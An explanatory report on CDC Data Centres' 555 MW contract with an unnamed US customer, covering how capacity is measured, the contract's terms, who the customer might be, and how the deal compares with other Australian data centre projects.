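# CDC's 555 MW data centre contract in Australia

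## CDC Data Centres and how data centre capacity is sold

On 5 May 2026, CDC Data Centres, an Australian company, signed a contract to supply 555 megawatts (MW) of data centre capacity to an unnamed customer in the United States. CDC is to deliver the capacity between April 2027 and March 2029 at campuses it is already developing, according to *CDC signs 555MW data centre contract with US customer* (2026), a stock exchange notice from Infratil, CDC's largest shareholder.

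### What the customer rents

CDC owns its data centres and leases out space inside them, an arrangement the industry calls colocation. CDC supplies the land, building, grid connection, cooling and security, so the customer does not have to find a site or negotiate with a grid company. The customer pays rent and brings its own servers and chips, so a contract with CDC does not itself include computing. CDC's leases averaged 26.9 years at March 2026, counting renewal options, according to Infratil's *Detailed Financial Information & Operating Metrics* (2026).

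Both sides measure capacity in megawatts because power affects what the building costs and what it can do more than floor space does. Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, so each extra megawatt of computing needs another megawatt of supply and the cooling to match. Infratil's *CDC investor presentation and guidance update* (2026) gives CDC's figures as roughly 130 to 250 kilowatts for a rack (a cabinet of servers) with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and 580 kilowatts or more for a rack of Feynman chips, two generations later, so the same floor area may need two to four times the power.

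The megawatts in a data centre contract are the most power the customer may draw at any moment. The energy it uses over a year is a separate quantity, measured in megawatt-hours. The 555 MW is what Infratil calls ICT (information and communications technology) capacity, which covers only the customer's own equipment. Cooling and other building systems need additional power. In one illustration for investors, CDC assumed they would need 20 MW for every 100 MW of customer equipment.

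### Signed, built and switched on

Contracted capacity is what customers have signed for, whether or not it has been built. Operating capacity is built and ready for customers, and deployed capacity is the part of it that customers have taken up. Companies also publish a pipeline, which is the total of their operating capacity, capacity under construction and planned future capacity. A customer may sign years before a building opens, as the American customer did, so an operator can have far more capacity under contract than in operation.

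CDC is in that position. Infratil's *Annual Results Presentation* (2026), published in May, shows that CDC had 671 MW operating and 572 MW under construction at 31 March 2026. By 30 September it had 350 MW deployed, 810 MW under construction and 1.1 gigawatts (GW, or 1,100 MW) under contract, according to Infratil's *Interim results for the period ended 30 September 2026* (2026).

The two lists are not directly comparable because Infratil changed its unit in between. The May figures are in "built" megawatts. A footnote to Infratil's *CDC Independent Valuation* (2026) explains that figures from the June quarter onwards are in "leasable" megawatts, which Infratil's *Investor newsletter* (2026) defines as "primary ICT capacity that is contractable or revenue generating". The newsletter also restates the March figures on the new basis, as 460 MW operating and 400 MW under construction. On that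 basis, capacity under construction doubled in six months, rather than growing by about 40% as the two lists suggest. Operating capacity rose by 90 MW to 550 MW in June, although it appears to shrink if the old March figure is compared with the new June one.

| | 31 March 2026, built MW | 31 March 2026, leasable MW | 30 September 2026, leasable MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 671 | 460 | 550 |
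| Under construction | 572 | 400 | 810 |
| Deployed | – | 220 (reported as "invoiced") | 350 |
| Contracted | – | about 475 | 1,100 |

Two entries in the table are calculated. The 550 MW for September is the March figure plus the 90 MW that CDC added during the half-year, and it matches the figure Infratil published for June. The 475 MW is the September total of 1.1 GW minus the 625 MW that CDC contracted in the previous six months, of which 555 MW came from the American deal.

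Cooling accounts for only part of the gap between built and leasable capacity. At CDC's illustrative ratio of 20 MW of building load per 100 MW of equipment, 460 MW of leasable capacity would correspond to about 550 MW of built capacity, well short of 671 MW. The word "primary" in the definition may mean that the older figures also counted reserve capacity, but that is a guess. No single ratio converts one basis into the other. Leasable capacity is about 70% of built capacity for sites operating or under construction, but the March figure for planned capacity rose in the restatement, from 1,663 to 1,740 MW. The leasable figures are the right ones for judging the contract, since Infratil says they line up with how it reports contracted capacity. On that basis, CDC had signed contracts equal to about four-fifths of the capacity it had built or was building at the end of September.

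Infratil does not seem to have published a definition of "deployed" capacity, but it most likely means the same as "invoiced ICT capacity", the capacity for which CDC bills customers. Infratil's May presentation put invoiced capacity at 220 MW. Infratil notes that billing starts only when the site is complete and the customer has activated its space. In May it expected CDC to start invoicing about 200 MW more by March 2027, for a total near 420 MW, and 350 MW in September is a plausible point on the way there. However, Infratil uses its labels inconsistently. Its table of operating metrics lists the same 220 MW as "contracted ICT capacity", although customers had by then signed for more than twice that amount.

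Because these labels are used loosely, press reports can get the figures wrong. Telecompaper's *Infratil lifts CDC earnings guidance as data centre capacity grows*, a trade report on the September results, states that CDC deployed 350 MW "during the half". Infratil gave 350 MW as the total in place at the end of the half-year, and 90 MW as the operating capacity added during it. If "deployed" means invoiced, the trade report cannot be right, because adding 350 MW to March's 220 MW would make 570 MW, more than CDC had in operation. On that reading, deployed capacity rose by about 130 MW.

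Customers could take up 130 MW while CDC opened only 90 MW because CDC had opened a lot of space the year before, and tenants had not yet installed equipment in much of it. In the year to March 2026, CDC's operating capacity rose from 318 to 671 built MW, while its rack utilisation, which also counts reserved space, fell from 78% to 62%. New buildings open in large blocks and customers fill them over the following months. CDC earns rent on that capacity at the end of this process, so operating capacity alone is a poor guide to income.

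### From Canberra to Auckland and Perth

Greg Boorer founded CDC in 2007 as Canberra Data Centres and still runs it. The company opened its first campus at Hume in Canberra in 2008, followed by Eastern Creek in Sydney in 2018, Hobsonville and Silverdale in Auckland in 2022, and Brooklyn in Melbourne in 2024. By March 2026, CDC had 18 data centres operating and five under construction, including its first in Perth.

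As CDC has grown, most of its capacity has come to be outside its home city, Canberra. Of the 671 MW built and operating in March 2026, Sydney had 237 MW, Melbourne 181 MW, Canberra 156 MW and Auckland 98 MW. Melbourne reached its total in about two years. CDC began building a second Melbourne campus, Laverton, in February 2025, and Infratil has described a plan for more than 785 MW in Victoria once both campuses are complete.

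Canberra was the natural base for a company that wanted government work, and government is still a large part of CDC's business. Infratil says CDC is built for federal agencies, operators of critical national infrastructure and large cloud companies. It also describes CDC as the only major operator in the region with "Certified Strategic" accreditation at every facility. This is the highest level in the Australian Government's Hosting Certification Framework, which covers, among other things, who owns and controls the companies that hold government data. The claim to be the only one is CDC's own, but a foreign-owned rival may find the accreditation hard to get.

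The other half of the customer base is the hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run cloud or AI computing at very large scale. A third group, neoclouds, are young companies that fill data centres with AI chips and rent out the computing. Infratil's chief executive, Jason Boyes, called them "an emerging customer segment" for CDC. CDC signed up one neocloud, the Australian firm Firmus Technologies, in October 2025. Their partnership, which also includes Nvidia, began with about 40 MW at a CDC site in Melbourne, with delivery expected to start by April 2026, according to Infratil's *CDC confirms new AI data centre contract* (2025).

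In March 2026 CDC told investors that it had won about 140 MW of contracts in roughly the previous six months, and presented this as evidence of strong demand. Six weeks later it signed 555 MW with one customer, nearly four times as much and almost fourteen times the first stage of the Firmus deal. The contract also concentrated much of CDC's business in a single tenant, since all its other customers together had contracted about 475 MW.

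### Who owns CDC and how it reports

At the time of the deal, Infratil, an infrastructure investor based in Wellington, held 49.7% of CDC. The Future Fund, Australia's sovereign wealth fund, held 34.5%, and the Commonwealth Superannuation Corporation, which manages pensions for federal employees and the military, held 12.0%. CDC's managers held the other 3.7% (figures are rounded). Together, the two Australian public institutions held almost as much as Infratil, which helped CDC present itself to government as aligned with the national interest.

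CDC is not listed on any exchange, but Infratil is listed in New Zealand and Australia, so most public information about CDC comes from Infratil's notices to shareholders. Exchange rules forbid Infratil from misleading shareholders, and its figures are the best available. However, it has a strong reason to present CDC favourably, because data centres make up just over half of its NZ$22 billion of assets, according to its September 2026 announcement *Data centre demand drives growth and guidance increase*.

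Both companies use a financial year that ends on 31 March and takes its name from the year in which it ends. FY26, as Infratil (2026) sets out in its annual report, ran from 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026. The years that matter for the contract are these:

- FY27: 1 April 2026 to 31 March 2027. CDC signed the contract in the second month of this year.
- FY28: 1 April 2027 to 31 March 2028. The first of the new capacity is due to start operating.
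- FY29: 1 April 2028 to 31 March 2029. The rest is due.

The first capacity is due in FY28, which runs from April 2027 to March 2028, so it could arrive up to nine months before calendar 2028 begins. HY27 is the first half of FY27, from April to September 2026.

The profit measure in almost every statement about CDC is EBITDAF, or earnings before interest, tax, depreciation, amortisation and fair value changes. Infratil also excludes impairments, gains or losses on selling investments, transaction costs, management incentive fees and one-off project costs. What remains is roughly rent minus the cost of running the buildings. Investors want such a measure because net profit can include gains that did not come from customers. In FY26, CDC had net revenue of A$533.9 million and EBITDAF of A$392.5 million, but its net profit after tax was A$1,261 million, more than twice its revenue. Profit can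 exceed revenue only with such gains, in this case presumably an increase in the valuation of its data centres, which EBITDAF excludes.

EBITDAF also excludes some real costs. It leaves out interest, although CDC had A$4.9 billion of net external debt in March 2026, and it leaves out the money CDC spends on construction. Auditors do not check EBITDAF, and because accounting standards do not define it, another company's figure may not be comparable. Infratil often reports "proportionate" EBITDAF, which is its own share of CDC's earnings converted into New Zealand dollars. Its FY26 figure of NZ$220.4 million therefore covers the same business and year as CDC's A$392.5 million.

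The value of a long lease depends on the tenant's ability to keep paying, so investors look at credit ratings. Agencies such as S&P and Moody's grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB, with plus and minus signs for finer steps (AA+, AA, AA-). Ratings from AAA to BBB- are investment grade, which means the agency considers the risk of default low. Moody's writes the same ten steps as Aaa, Aa1, Aa2 and so on down to Baa3. Lower-rated debt is called speculative, or "junk", and borrowers pay higher interest on it, partly because many pension funds and insurers limit how much of it they may hold.

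Investment grade covers a wide range of credit ratings. Moody's rates CDC's Australian business Baa2, which is equivalent to BBB and one step above the lowest investment-grade rating. AAA is eight steps higher. Infratil reported in November 2026 that more than 90% of CDC's revenue comes from investment-grade customers, but did not break that figure down by rating. Infratil describes the American customer as "high-end investment grade", which doesn't correspond to a specific rating on either scale.

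## What the contract says and who signed it

Neither CDC nor its customer has published the contract. Its terms are known from Infratil's notice to the stock exchanges on 5 May, the attached slides and a call with investors the next morning. CDC's chief executive, Greg Boorer, signed the contract on 4 May after six months of negotiations, according to Chanticleer (2026), the business column of the *Australian Financial Review*.

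### Size, sites and start dates

CDC is to supply the 555 MW "across CDC campuses that are already under development", according to Infratil. The plural means at least two sites, though short accounts often describe a single 555 MW data centre. Infratil has not named the sites. Sydney and Melbourne are the most likely locations, because in March 2026 they accounted for about four-fifths of the capacity that CDC planned to build after its current projects. CDC planned less than 200 MW of built capacity in the rest of Australia.

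The 1 GW in the title of the slides, "CDC Contract Update – Growing Beyond 1GW", is the total of CDC's contracts with all its customers. The American customer accounts for a little over half of it. The title is easy to misread, and some accounts say the project itself can grow past 1 GW, but neither the notice nor the slides mention any right for this customer to expand.

The customer may have a right of first offer, as some of CDC's earlier customers did. Infratil's January 2024 notice, *CDC signs large new customer contracts*, counted "reservations and rights of first offer" in the growth of contracted capacity. A right of first offer obliges the landlord to offer new space to one customer before anyone else, but the customer doesn't have to take it. If CDC still counted that way in 2026, part of the 555 MW might not be a firm order. That seems unlikely, because CDC expects to be invoicing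 for all its contracted capacity by March 2029.

The capacity is due to start operating over FY28 and FY29, with an estimated 155 to 200 MW in the first year and 355 to 400 MW in the second. The estimate is based on a chart in Infratil's slides, which shows about 220 MW invoiced by March 2026, followed by another 200 MW in FY27, 200 MW in FY28 and 400 MW in FY29, for a total of 1,020 MW. Subtracting the American customer's 555 MW leaves 465 MW for other customers. CDC expects to be invoicing 420 MW of that by March 2027, before the American customer's first capacity opens, so other customers have only about 45 MW still to come, which could fall in either year.

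About two-thirds of the contract falls in the second year, based on these rounded figures. A delay of a few months late in the programme could push a large block of capacity past March 2029. On Infratil's results call of 26 May, its chief executive, Jason Boyes, said he expects full deployment "over FY29" and the first full year of earnings in FY30 (*Q4 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

The phrase "already under development" describes the campuses, but some of the buildings were not yet under construction. At the end of March, CDC had 860 MW of leasable capacity operating or under construction, about 160 MW less than it had sold once it signed the American contract. At least that much had to come from buildings CDC had not started by then. Its capacity under construction had doubled by the end of June, according to Infratil's August newsletter.

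Even professional analysts could miss this in May, because Infratil had not yet published the leasable figures. On the results call, Wade Gardiner of Craigs Investment Partners estimated that CDC would have about 1.2 GW once it finished its current buildings, and had sold about 1 GW of that. He had apparently added up built megawatts and compared them with contracts, which CDC counts in leasable megawatts, the smaller measure. Boyes did not correct him. Quartr's *Infratil (IFT) Status update summary* (2026), a summary of the investor call of 6 May, describes the campuses as "already well advanced in development, minimizing execution risk". That may be true of the land and power connections, but it overstates progress on buildings that CDC had not yet started.

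The 555 MW is almost certainly all in Australia. Infratil's slide reads "New contract utilises capacity in development in Australia". Quartr writes that the "expansion utilizes sites in Australia and New Zealand", but the same sentence goes on to discuss CDC's whole 2.9 GW pipeline, which does include New Zealand, so Quartr probably confused the contract with the pipeline.

### One contract or several

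In the notice, Boorer refers to "today's new contracts", but he writes "this agreement" in his next sentence, and the headline and the rest of the text describe one contract. The slides use the singular throughout, and on 26 May Boyes spoke of a "555-megawatt customer contract". Neither the slides nor Quartr's summary of the call explains the plural.

The simplest explanation is that one customer signed several documents, perhaps a framework agreement and a lease for each campus, as large tenants often do. Boorer may also have been including a smaller contract with another customer, since CDC signed about 70 MW of other business between April and September. That would not change the size of the American deal, because Infratil attributes all 555 MW to one customer.

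If a single lease covers every campus, a serious delay at one site might give the customer grounds to renegotiate the whole deal. A late building in Melbourne need not affect the customer's obligations in Sydney if each campus has its own lease.

### Ten years, with options for twenty more

The notice describes a "30-year contract" that is "inclusive of renewal options of up to 20 years", so the customer has committed to 10 years. The slides state this directly as a "10-year minimum term (up to 30 years total term)".

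The Motley Fool's *Infratil shares*, a report for retail investors, instead describes a 30-year contract "with options to extend by 20 years". That would bind the customer for three times as long and allow the contract to run for 50 years. According to a note at the foot of the article, the publisher used a large language model for the first summary of the announcement, which may have caused the error. In the trade press, w.media's *CDC lands 555MW deal to push contracted capacity past 1GW* (2026) correctly gives a minimum of 10 years and a maximum of 30. Citi's analysts also read it as a 10-year agreement with options, according to Ecuyer's *CDC, Renewables Power Infratil's Potential* (2026).

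The contract will run for 30 years only if the customer uses every renewal option. CDC normally has to let the customer renew but can't require it to. The customer will presumably renew if the space is still useful and the rent is competitive. If newer buildings are cheaper or better suited to the chips of the late 2030s, CDC will have to lower its price or find another tenant.

Infratil has not said when the 10 years begin. Data centre leases usually start when the landlord hands over the space, so each block of capacity may have its own start date. In that case, the first commitments would expire in 2037 or 2038 and the last in 2039. If the customer used all its options, the contract would end between 2057 and 2059. Infratil also has not said whether the 20 years come as two 10-year options, four 5-year options or something else. This matters to CDC because shorter options give the customer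 more chances to leave.

The average length of CDC's leases also includes options, so it overstates how long tenants have to stay. Infratil reported an average of 28.4 years in its slides of 5 May and 26.9 years in its operating metrics for March.

Ten years is not unusually short for this kind of customer. In June 2026 Kao Data, a British data centre company that Infratil part-owns, signed a 10-year agreement with the neocloud Nebius for 22 MW. But CDC's 555 MW contract is about 25 times as large, and its buildings should last much longer than 10 years, so CDC is taking a bigger risk on what happens after the first term.

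### What CDC has not disclosed

*Infratil Shares Surge as CDC Signs Monster Data Center Deal* (Withers, Bloomberg, 2026) reports that CDC gave no financial details of the contract on the investor call. Neither the rent per megawatt nor the total contract value has been published. Infratil's earnings forecasts cover all CDC's contracts together, so any estimate of what this customer pays has to start from an average that includes government agencies and smaller tenants. A customer taking 555 MW at once probably negotiated a lower rate than theirs.

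The rules on termination are also secret, so outsiders can't tell how firm the 10-year commitment is. "Minimum term" suggests that the customer can't simply leave early, but many long leases let a tenant do so for a fee, which a very rich tenant can afford.

A landlord that promises space by a certain date usually owes compensation if it delivers late, and the tenant may be able to cancel after a long enough delay. Infratil has not mentioned either term. It does warn that CDC's FY28 earnings are "subject to timing of build delivery and customer activation", so it regards delay by either side as a real possibility.

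Billing starts only when the customer activates its space, so CDC could finish a building on time and still receive no rent because the customer's chips had not arrived. Landlords often protect themselves by setting a date after which the tenant pays whether or not it has moved in, but Infratil has not said whether this contract has one. Without one, CDC carries part of the risk of a chip shortage.

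It is also unclear which legal entity signed. Large American companies often rent property abroad through local subsidiaries. Lenders then want a guarantee from the parent, because the subsidiary may have few assets. Infratil described the customer as "high-end investment grade", which would be misleading if the parent had no obligation to pay. The parent therefore probably signed the contract or guaranteed it, but Infratil has not confirmed either.

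There is no information about what the customer will do with the space. Boorer called Australia "a global hub for intelligence generation", which points to AI but doesn't settle whether the customer will train new models there or run existing ones for its users. Training a large model works best when the chips are close together, because they exchange data constantly, while a company can run models for users from many separate sites. Capacity spread over several campuses therefore fits running models slightly better. Ecuyer reports that CDC's management said at a Macquarie conference that Australia suits American hyperscalers "looking to serve growing international demand", which also fits that use slightly better. This evidence is weak, because one of the campuses could be large enough for training, and the customer may well do both, alongside ordinary cloud computing.

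### Who the customer is

As of early December 2026, neither CDC nor Infratil had publicly named the customer. Infratil's August newsletter refers only to the "555 megawatt (MW) contract", and its 18 November results announcement includes the deal in the half-year's new contracts without naming the customer.

The customer is officially described as being from the United States and "high-end investment grade". That phrase reasonably suggests a rating of A- or better, since it would be a strange way to describe a company near the bottom of the investment-grade range. Such a rating would rule out most neoclouds. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave, the best-known American neocloud, had a speculative-grade rating, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating.

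Quartr, Chanticleer, Citi and Stock Analysis' *Infratil Earnings Call Transcripts*, a collection of short call summaries, also call the customer a hyperscaler, though Infratil's notice does not. These accounts may all rely on CDC's management, which would know whether the description is correct.

Only a few companies fit the description of a highly rated American hyperscaler. At the end of 2025, S&P rated Microsoft AAA, Google's parent Alphabet AA+, Amazon AA and Meta AA-. Oracle also runs a large cloud business, but few people would call its BBB rating at the time high-end. That rating was equivalent to Moody's rating of CDC.

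Amazon is the only company that has been named as the possible customer. A headline on Chanticleer's column of 6 May described the customer as "thought to be AWS" (Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business), but the column refers only to an "unnamed US hyperscaler". Neither CDC nor Amazon has confirmed the report. It is plausible because Amazon said in June 2025 that it would invest A$20 billion in Australian data centres by 2029, the calendar year in which CDC is due to deliver the last of the capacity.

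Microsoft fits almost as well as Amazon. It has run part of its Azure cloud service from CDC's buildings in Canberra since 2018. Google also has cloud operations in Sydney and Melbourne. Amazon is the best guess on the public evidence, but that evidence is only one headline and a good fit, which is too little to base a valuation of CDC on.

In October 2025 Mark Woodruff, who writes for the share-market news site FNArena, reported talk of a contract between CDC and OpenAI linked to AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. No such contract has been announced, and OpenAI would not fit the credit description well.

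The other is Anthropic. On 28 May 2026 Ecuyer passed on media speculation that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was comparing Australian data centre providers to buy 300 to 500 MW for training models. That is close to 555 MW, but CDC had signed its contract more than three weeks earlier, so a company still choosing a provider is unlikely to have been the customer. Anthropic has since backed a separate project, the Western Downs Digital Park in Queensland. The project cleared a federal check on 25 November and still needs local council approval, according to *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next* (Sean, 2026).

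Even so, an AI company could end up using CDC's buildings. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing to AI developers, and any of them could sign a lease with CDC and fill the space with chips for one of those developers. In that case CDC's rent would depend on the hyperscaler's credit, but whether the hyperscaler renewed might depend on how its client was doing. A high credit rating is good evidence that the customer can pay for 10 years, but it doesn't show whether the customer will want the space for 30.

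The contract should nonetheless improve the average credit quality of CDC's tenants. Stock Analysis reports that the deal takes CDC to "nearly 100% investment-grade counterparties". A rough calculation gives about 95% of contracted capacity, assuming that investment-grade customers account for 90% of the other 465 MW and all 555 MW of the new contract. The published figure was still "more than 90%" in November, as one would expect, because it measures revenue and the American customer has not started paying rent.

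### Why the name is secret

Hyperscalers usually make their landlords sign confidentiality agreements. A company that reveals where it is renting 555 MW, and when it will get the capacity, shows its rivals how fast it plans to grow in that market. Landowners, builders and power suppliers could use the same information to raise their prices while the company is still negotiating for other sites. Confidentiality also helps with security because fewer people know which buildings hold a company's systems.

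Withholding the customer's name is common in other data centre deals. ITPro's *Pure DC announces Europe's largest standalone hyperscale data center lease in Amsterdam* covers a project of more than €1 billion whose developer also did not name its customer. CDC left its customers unnamed when it announced over 110 MW of contracts in January 2024, and again when it announced about 100 MW in September 2025 in Infratil's *CDC confirms new contracted capacity*.

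CDC's contract with Firmus in October 2025 was an exception to this secrecy. Firmus is a young company that needs to attract customers and investors, so it had reason to publicise the deal, and it announced the partnership at an Nvidia event in Sydney. A hyperscaler has little to gain from that kind of publicity. But because of the secrecy, CDC's investors can't look up the credit rating behind more than half of the company's contracted capacity and have to rely on Infratil's three-word description of it.

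## Whether it is Australia's largest

As of early December 2026, CDC's deal is probably the largest data centre contract announced in Australia. The next largest known contract is a lease that the AI company Anthropic signed in September for part of a planned campus in Queensland, probably for about 360 MW. This comparison covers only public contracts, and several companies have proposed campuses much larger than 555 MW.

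### What CDC claimed

Infratil's notice opens by calling the deal "the largest data centre contract in Australia's history". Boyes and Boorer make similar claims later in the notice, which a footnote says are based on CDC's own assessment of public information as at March 2026, about two months before CDC signed. The opening sentence has no footnote but is presumably based on the same assessment.

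The claim holds up against NEXTDC, CDC's main rival listed on the Australian stock exchange. At the end of 2025, NEXTDC had a little over 400 MW under contract across all its customers, so none of its contracts then could have matched 555 MW. A later contract of that size would have more than doubled NEXTDC's total, and exchange rules would have required the company to announce it.

AirTrunk's contracts are harder to check because it belongs to a group led by the investment firm Blackstone and doesn't have to disclose them to a stock exchange. It builds large campuses for hyperscalers, so it could have a bigger contract that outsiders don't know about. That seems unlikely, because buildings on that scale need planning approval and large construction contracts, which usually become public. Hyperscalers also build data centres for themselves, which don't appear in a ranking of contracts because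 there is no landlord.

CDC's record is measured in megawatts, and a ranking by value could differ. Data Center World's *Data Center Digest* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay the cloud startup Nscale $45 billion over six years for 460 MW in West Virginia. CDC's contract covers more megawatts, but Nscale appears to be supplying computing as well as space, and providing both costs far more per megawatt. CDC has not published its price, so outsiders can't tell whether its contract is also Australia's most valuable.

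### Contracts, campuses, operating sites and proposals

A contract's size is the total capacity one customer has agreed to take, even if it is spread across several sites. CDC will supply the 555 MW from at least two campuses, so the contract's size doesn't show which campus is the largest. A campus is a group of buildings in one place, and owners usually quote the capacity it will have when complete, which may be many years away. An operating site's size includes only the capacity that is ready for customers. Proposals have the largest figures because a developer can apply to build a gigawatt before it has a customer, planning approval or a grid connection.

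These measures differ widely even within CDC. In March 2026 it had 237 MW built and operating in Sydney, more than in any other city, so its largest operating site had less than half the capacity of the new contract.

Another project can therefore be Australia's largest without taking CDC's record. The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026), for example, describes the Western Downs Digital Park, the Queensland campus where Anthropic has its lease, as the largest data centre yet proposed in the country. This ranks the campus among proposals, and none of it has been built.

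### Is 555 MW really 40% of national capacity?

Infratil's notice says the contract "equates to about 40%" of the capacity operating in all Australian data centres in 2025. That implies a national total of about 1.4 GW.

The industry body Data Centres Australia puts operating capacity at 1.6 GW across 163 data centres, according to Radar Digital's *Queensland suspends license for Anthropic data center* (2026). The contract equals about 35% of that capacity. The two estimates are compatible because the second dates from November 2026 and the industry grew in between. CDC alone opened 90 MW in June, nearly half the difference. The 40% figure is therefore reasonable for 2025, although an industry body is not a fully independent check.

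The bigger uncertainty is how capacity is measured. CDC counts the 555 MW as leasable capacity, but neither national figure comes with a definition. CDC had about 570 MW of built capacity operating in Australia in March 2026, which would be about 40% of a 1.4 GW market. Its leasable capacity would be roughly 390 MW, or about 28% of that market, if the ratio of leasable to built capacity is the same in Australia as in Auckland. If the national total includes building systems or reserve capacity, putting the contract at 40% of the market understates its size, because the contract would exceed 555 MW if measured the same way.

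The percentage also compares future capacity with a past total, and Australia should have much more capacity by the time CDC delivers the last of the 555 MW. *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026) cites a forecast of 3.9 GW by 2030. The contract would then account for about 14% of national capacity and about a quarter of the growth between now and then, which is still a very large share for one customer.

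### The main rivals

The sizes below are measured in different ways. Where a developer has given only a headline figure, it may include power for cooling and other building systems.

| Contract or project | Size | Customer | Status | Latest information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC contract, several campuses | 555 MW | Unnamed US company | Signed, due April 2027 to March 2029 | November 2026 |
| Anthropic lease, Western Downs, Queensland | Probably about 360 MW | Anthropic | Signed with conditions; planning decision paused | December 2026 |
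| Western Downs, whole campus | 1.44 GW | Anthropic, first stage only | Proposed | December 2026 |
| NEXTDC S7, Sydney | 550 MW | OpenAI, under a memorandum | Planned | December 2025 |
| AirTrunk SYD3 expansion, Sydney | Perhaps a little over 200 MW, estimated from cost | Not named | Construction contract awarded | August 2026 |
| Glendenning Road, Sydney | 235 MW maximum demand | Reportedly Amazon Web Services | Approved | Undated report |
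| Skylab, Cooke Plains, South Australia | 1.2 GW | Not named | Proposed | December 2026 |
| Quantum DC, Tungkillo, South Australia | 1.2 GW | Not named | Proposed | October 2026 |
| Project Ares, Northern Territory | 1 GW | Not named | Proposed; first power date withdrawn | November 2026 |
| Project Meridien, Western Australia | 1 GW | Not named | Proposed | October 2026 |

#### Anthropic at Western Downs

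Press reports give two sizes for the Western Downs campus. Sean reports 1.44 GW of IT capacity, or about 360 MW for each of four buildings, citing the developer's application to the federal environment regulator. MacroBusiness' *New QLD data centre precinct set to consume one-quarter of state's electricity* (2026) gives a peak of 2.16 GW "across four 360 MW data halls", though four such halls would total only 1.44 GW.

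The larger number probably includes cooling and other systems. The first phase consists of one building and a 540 megavolt-ampere (MVA) substation, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Zerra DC Files Plans For Large Data Center Campus In Queensland, Australia*. A substation that size can deliver up to 540 MW, so four could deliver up to 2.16 GW. Voltgrid News' *Anthropic Queensland Data Centre* (2026) warns against reading 1.44 GW as IT capacity, because the sources it consulted didn't define the figure. That reading still seems fairly safe, given Sean's account of the federal application and the size of the substation.

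Whether CDC's contract is Australia's largest depends on how much of the campus Anthropic leased. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*, describes the lease as covering a 2.16 GW campus, which would make it nearly four times as large as CDC's contract. But Voltgrid News and Sean both say that Anthropic signed only for the first stage. If the first stage is one building, the lease is for about 360 MW. Even the full 540 MW from the substation would be less than CDC's 555 MW.

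"Stage one" might mean two buildings, 1A and 1B. The developer calls two of the later buildings 1B and 2A, so the first is presumably 1A. If stage one includes both 1A and 1B, Anthropic would have about 720 MW and CDC would have lost its record in September. One building is more likely, because the planning application treats the first phase as a single building and Radar Digital reports that Anthropic intended to use "the first building" in 2027.

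Even a 720 MW lease would be less certain to go ahead than CDC's contract. Voltgrid News reports that Anthropic's lease depends on approval from Australia's Foreign Investment Review Board. The campus also still needs planning approval. On 27 November the Queensland government told the local council to hold its decision for 60 business days, which pushes the decision into 2027. Nearly 600 public submissions opposed the project or asked for a delay. One came from Shell's Queensland gas business, which wants a guarantee that the campus won't affect its operations. CDC, by contrast, is using campuses it was already developing.

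In July 2026, Switzer (2026) raised the possibility of another large deal in *Anthropic's $21.6b Aussie grab*, which commented on an *Australian Financial Review* story that Anthropic wanted part of Australia's data centre network. Constantin describes the September agreement as Anthropic's first Australian lease, so any deal under discussion in July had not become a signed lease before then. No other contract announced between May and early December appears to come close to 555 MW.

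#### NEXTDC and OpenAI

NEXTDC's S7 campus at Eastern Creek in Sydney is planned at 550 MW, 5 MW less than CDC's contract. In December 2025 NEXTDC and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding to develop it as an AI campus. Such a memorandum usually sets out what both sides hope to agree on and doesn't oblige the customer to rent anything. Reuters later called the arrangement an "offtake deal" (Kanchwala), which sounds firmer than a memorandum.

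If OpenAI signed for the whole of NEXTDC's S7 campus at its planned size, the contract would be 5 MW smaller than CDC's. NEXTDC would need to enlarge S7 by only about 1% for a whole-campus contract to exceed CDC's. A lease for only the first building or two would be much smaller.

#### AirTrunk and Amazon

AirTrunk's newest large project is the expansion of its SYD3 campus in western Sydney. The Australian builder A W Edwards won the €1.2 billion construction contract (Quirke, 2026, *Bouygues to build €1.2bn data centre in Sydney*). The price gives a rough idea of the size. Telecompaper's *AWS-linked Sydney data centre development approved at 235 MW* reports that another approved project in western Sydney, on Glendenning Road, has an estimated cost of A$2.17 billion and a maximum demand of about 235 MW. At a similar cost per megawatt, AirTrunk's €1.2 billion, or about A$2.1 billion, would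 pay for a little over 200 MW. This estimate is loose because it compares a building contract with a developer's estimate for a whole project, but the contract is probably too small for 555 MW.

AirTrunk has also planned a campus of about 350 MW in Melbourne. A contract for the whole campus would be smaller than CDC's, although one covering several AirTrunk campuses could be larger.

The Glendenning Road project is reportedly for Amazon Web Services, which one newspaper headline linked to CDC's contract. Large cloud companies often use both their own buildings and rented space in the same city, so this is not evidence against Amazon being CDC's customer.

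#### The gigawatt proposals

Skylab's planned data centre at Cooke Plains, in South Australia's Coorong district, would have more than twice the 555 MW capacity in CDC's contract. Skylab has raised the proposed capacity from about 800 MW to 1.2 GW, and its new energy plan includes up to 840 MW of gas-fired generation, according to w.media's *Skylab upsizes South Australia data centre to 1.2GW* (2026). Developers can change a proposal's size long before they build anything, so it is weak evidence of what will open.

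Quantum DC plans another 1.2 GW in the same state, at Tungkillo, about 55 km from Adelaide. The project would have three data centre buildings with their own gas turbines and still needs local approval, according to ServerNews' *Quantum DC намерена построить кампус ЦОД мощностью 1,2 ГВт* (2026), a Russian trade report.

Project Ares is a 1 GW campus that the developer Energy North wants to build at Murranji Station, nearly 700 km south of Darwin. *Outback data centre's first power date scrapped* (Howland, 2026) reports that Energy North expected first power in June 2028, but dropped that date after the Northern Territory's environment regulator said it needed more time to decide what requirements the project must meet. The regulator is waiting for federal policy on data centres. The energy minister, Chris Bowen, has indicated that the policy will require renewable power, and has ruled out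 exceptions for Queensland and the Northern Territory, which want to allow gas. If the policy does require renewable power, Skylab and Quantum DC may also have to change their plans.

Gingerah Energy proposes to run Project Meridien, a 1 GW data centre in Western Australia's remote Kimberley region, without a grid connection, using 5.2 GW of solar, 1.5 GW of wind and a large battery. Enerdata's *Gingerah Energy plans a 1 GW data centre* (2026) reports that the company submitted the project for federal environmental assessment in October.

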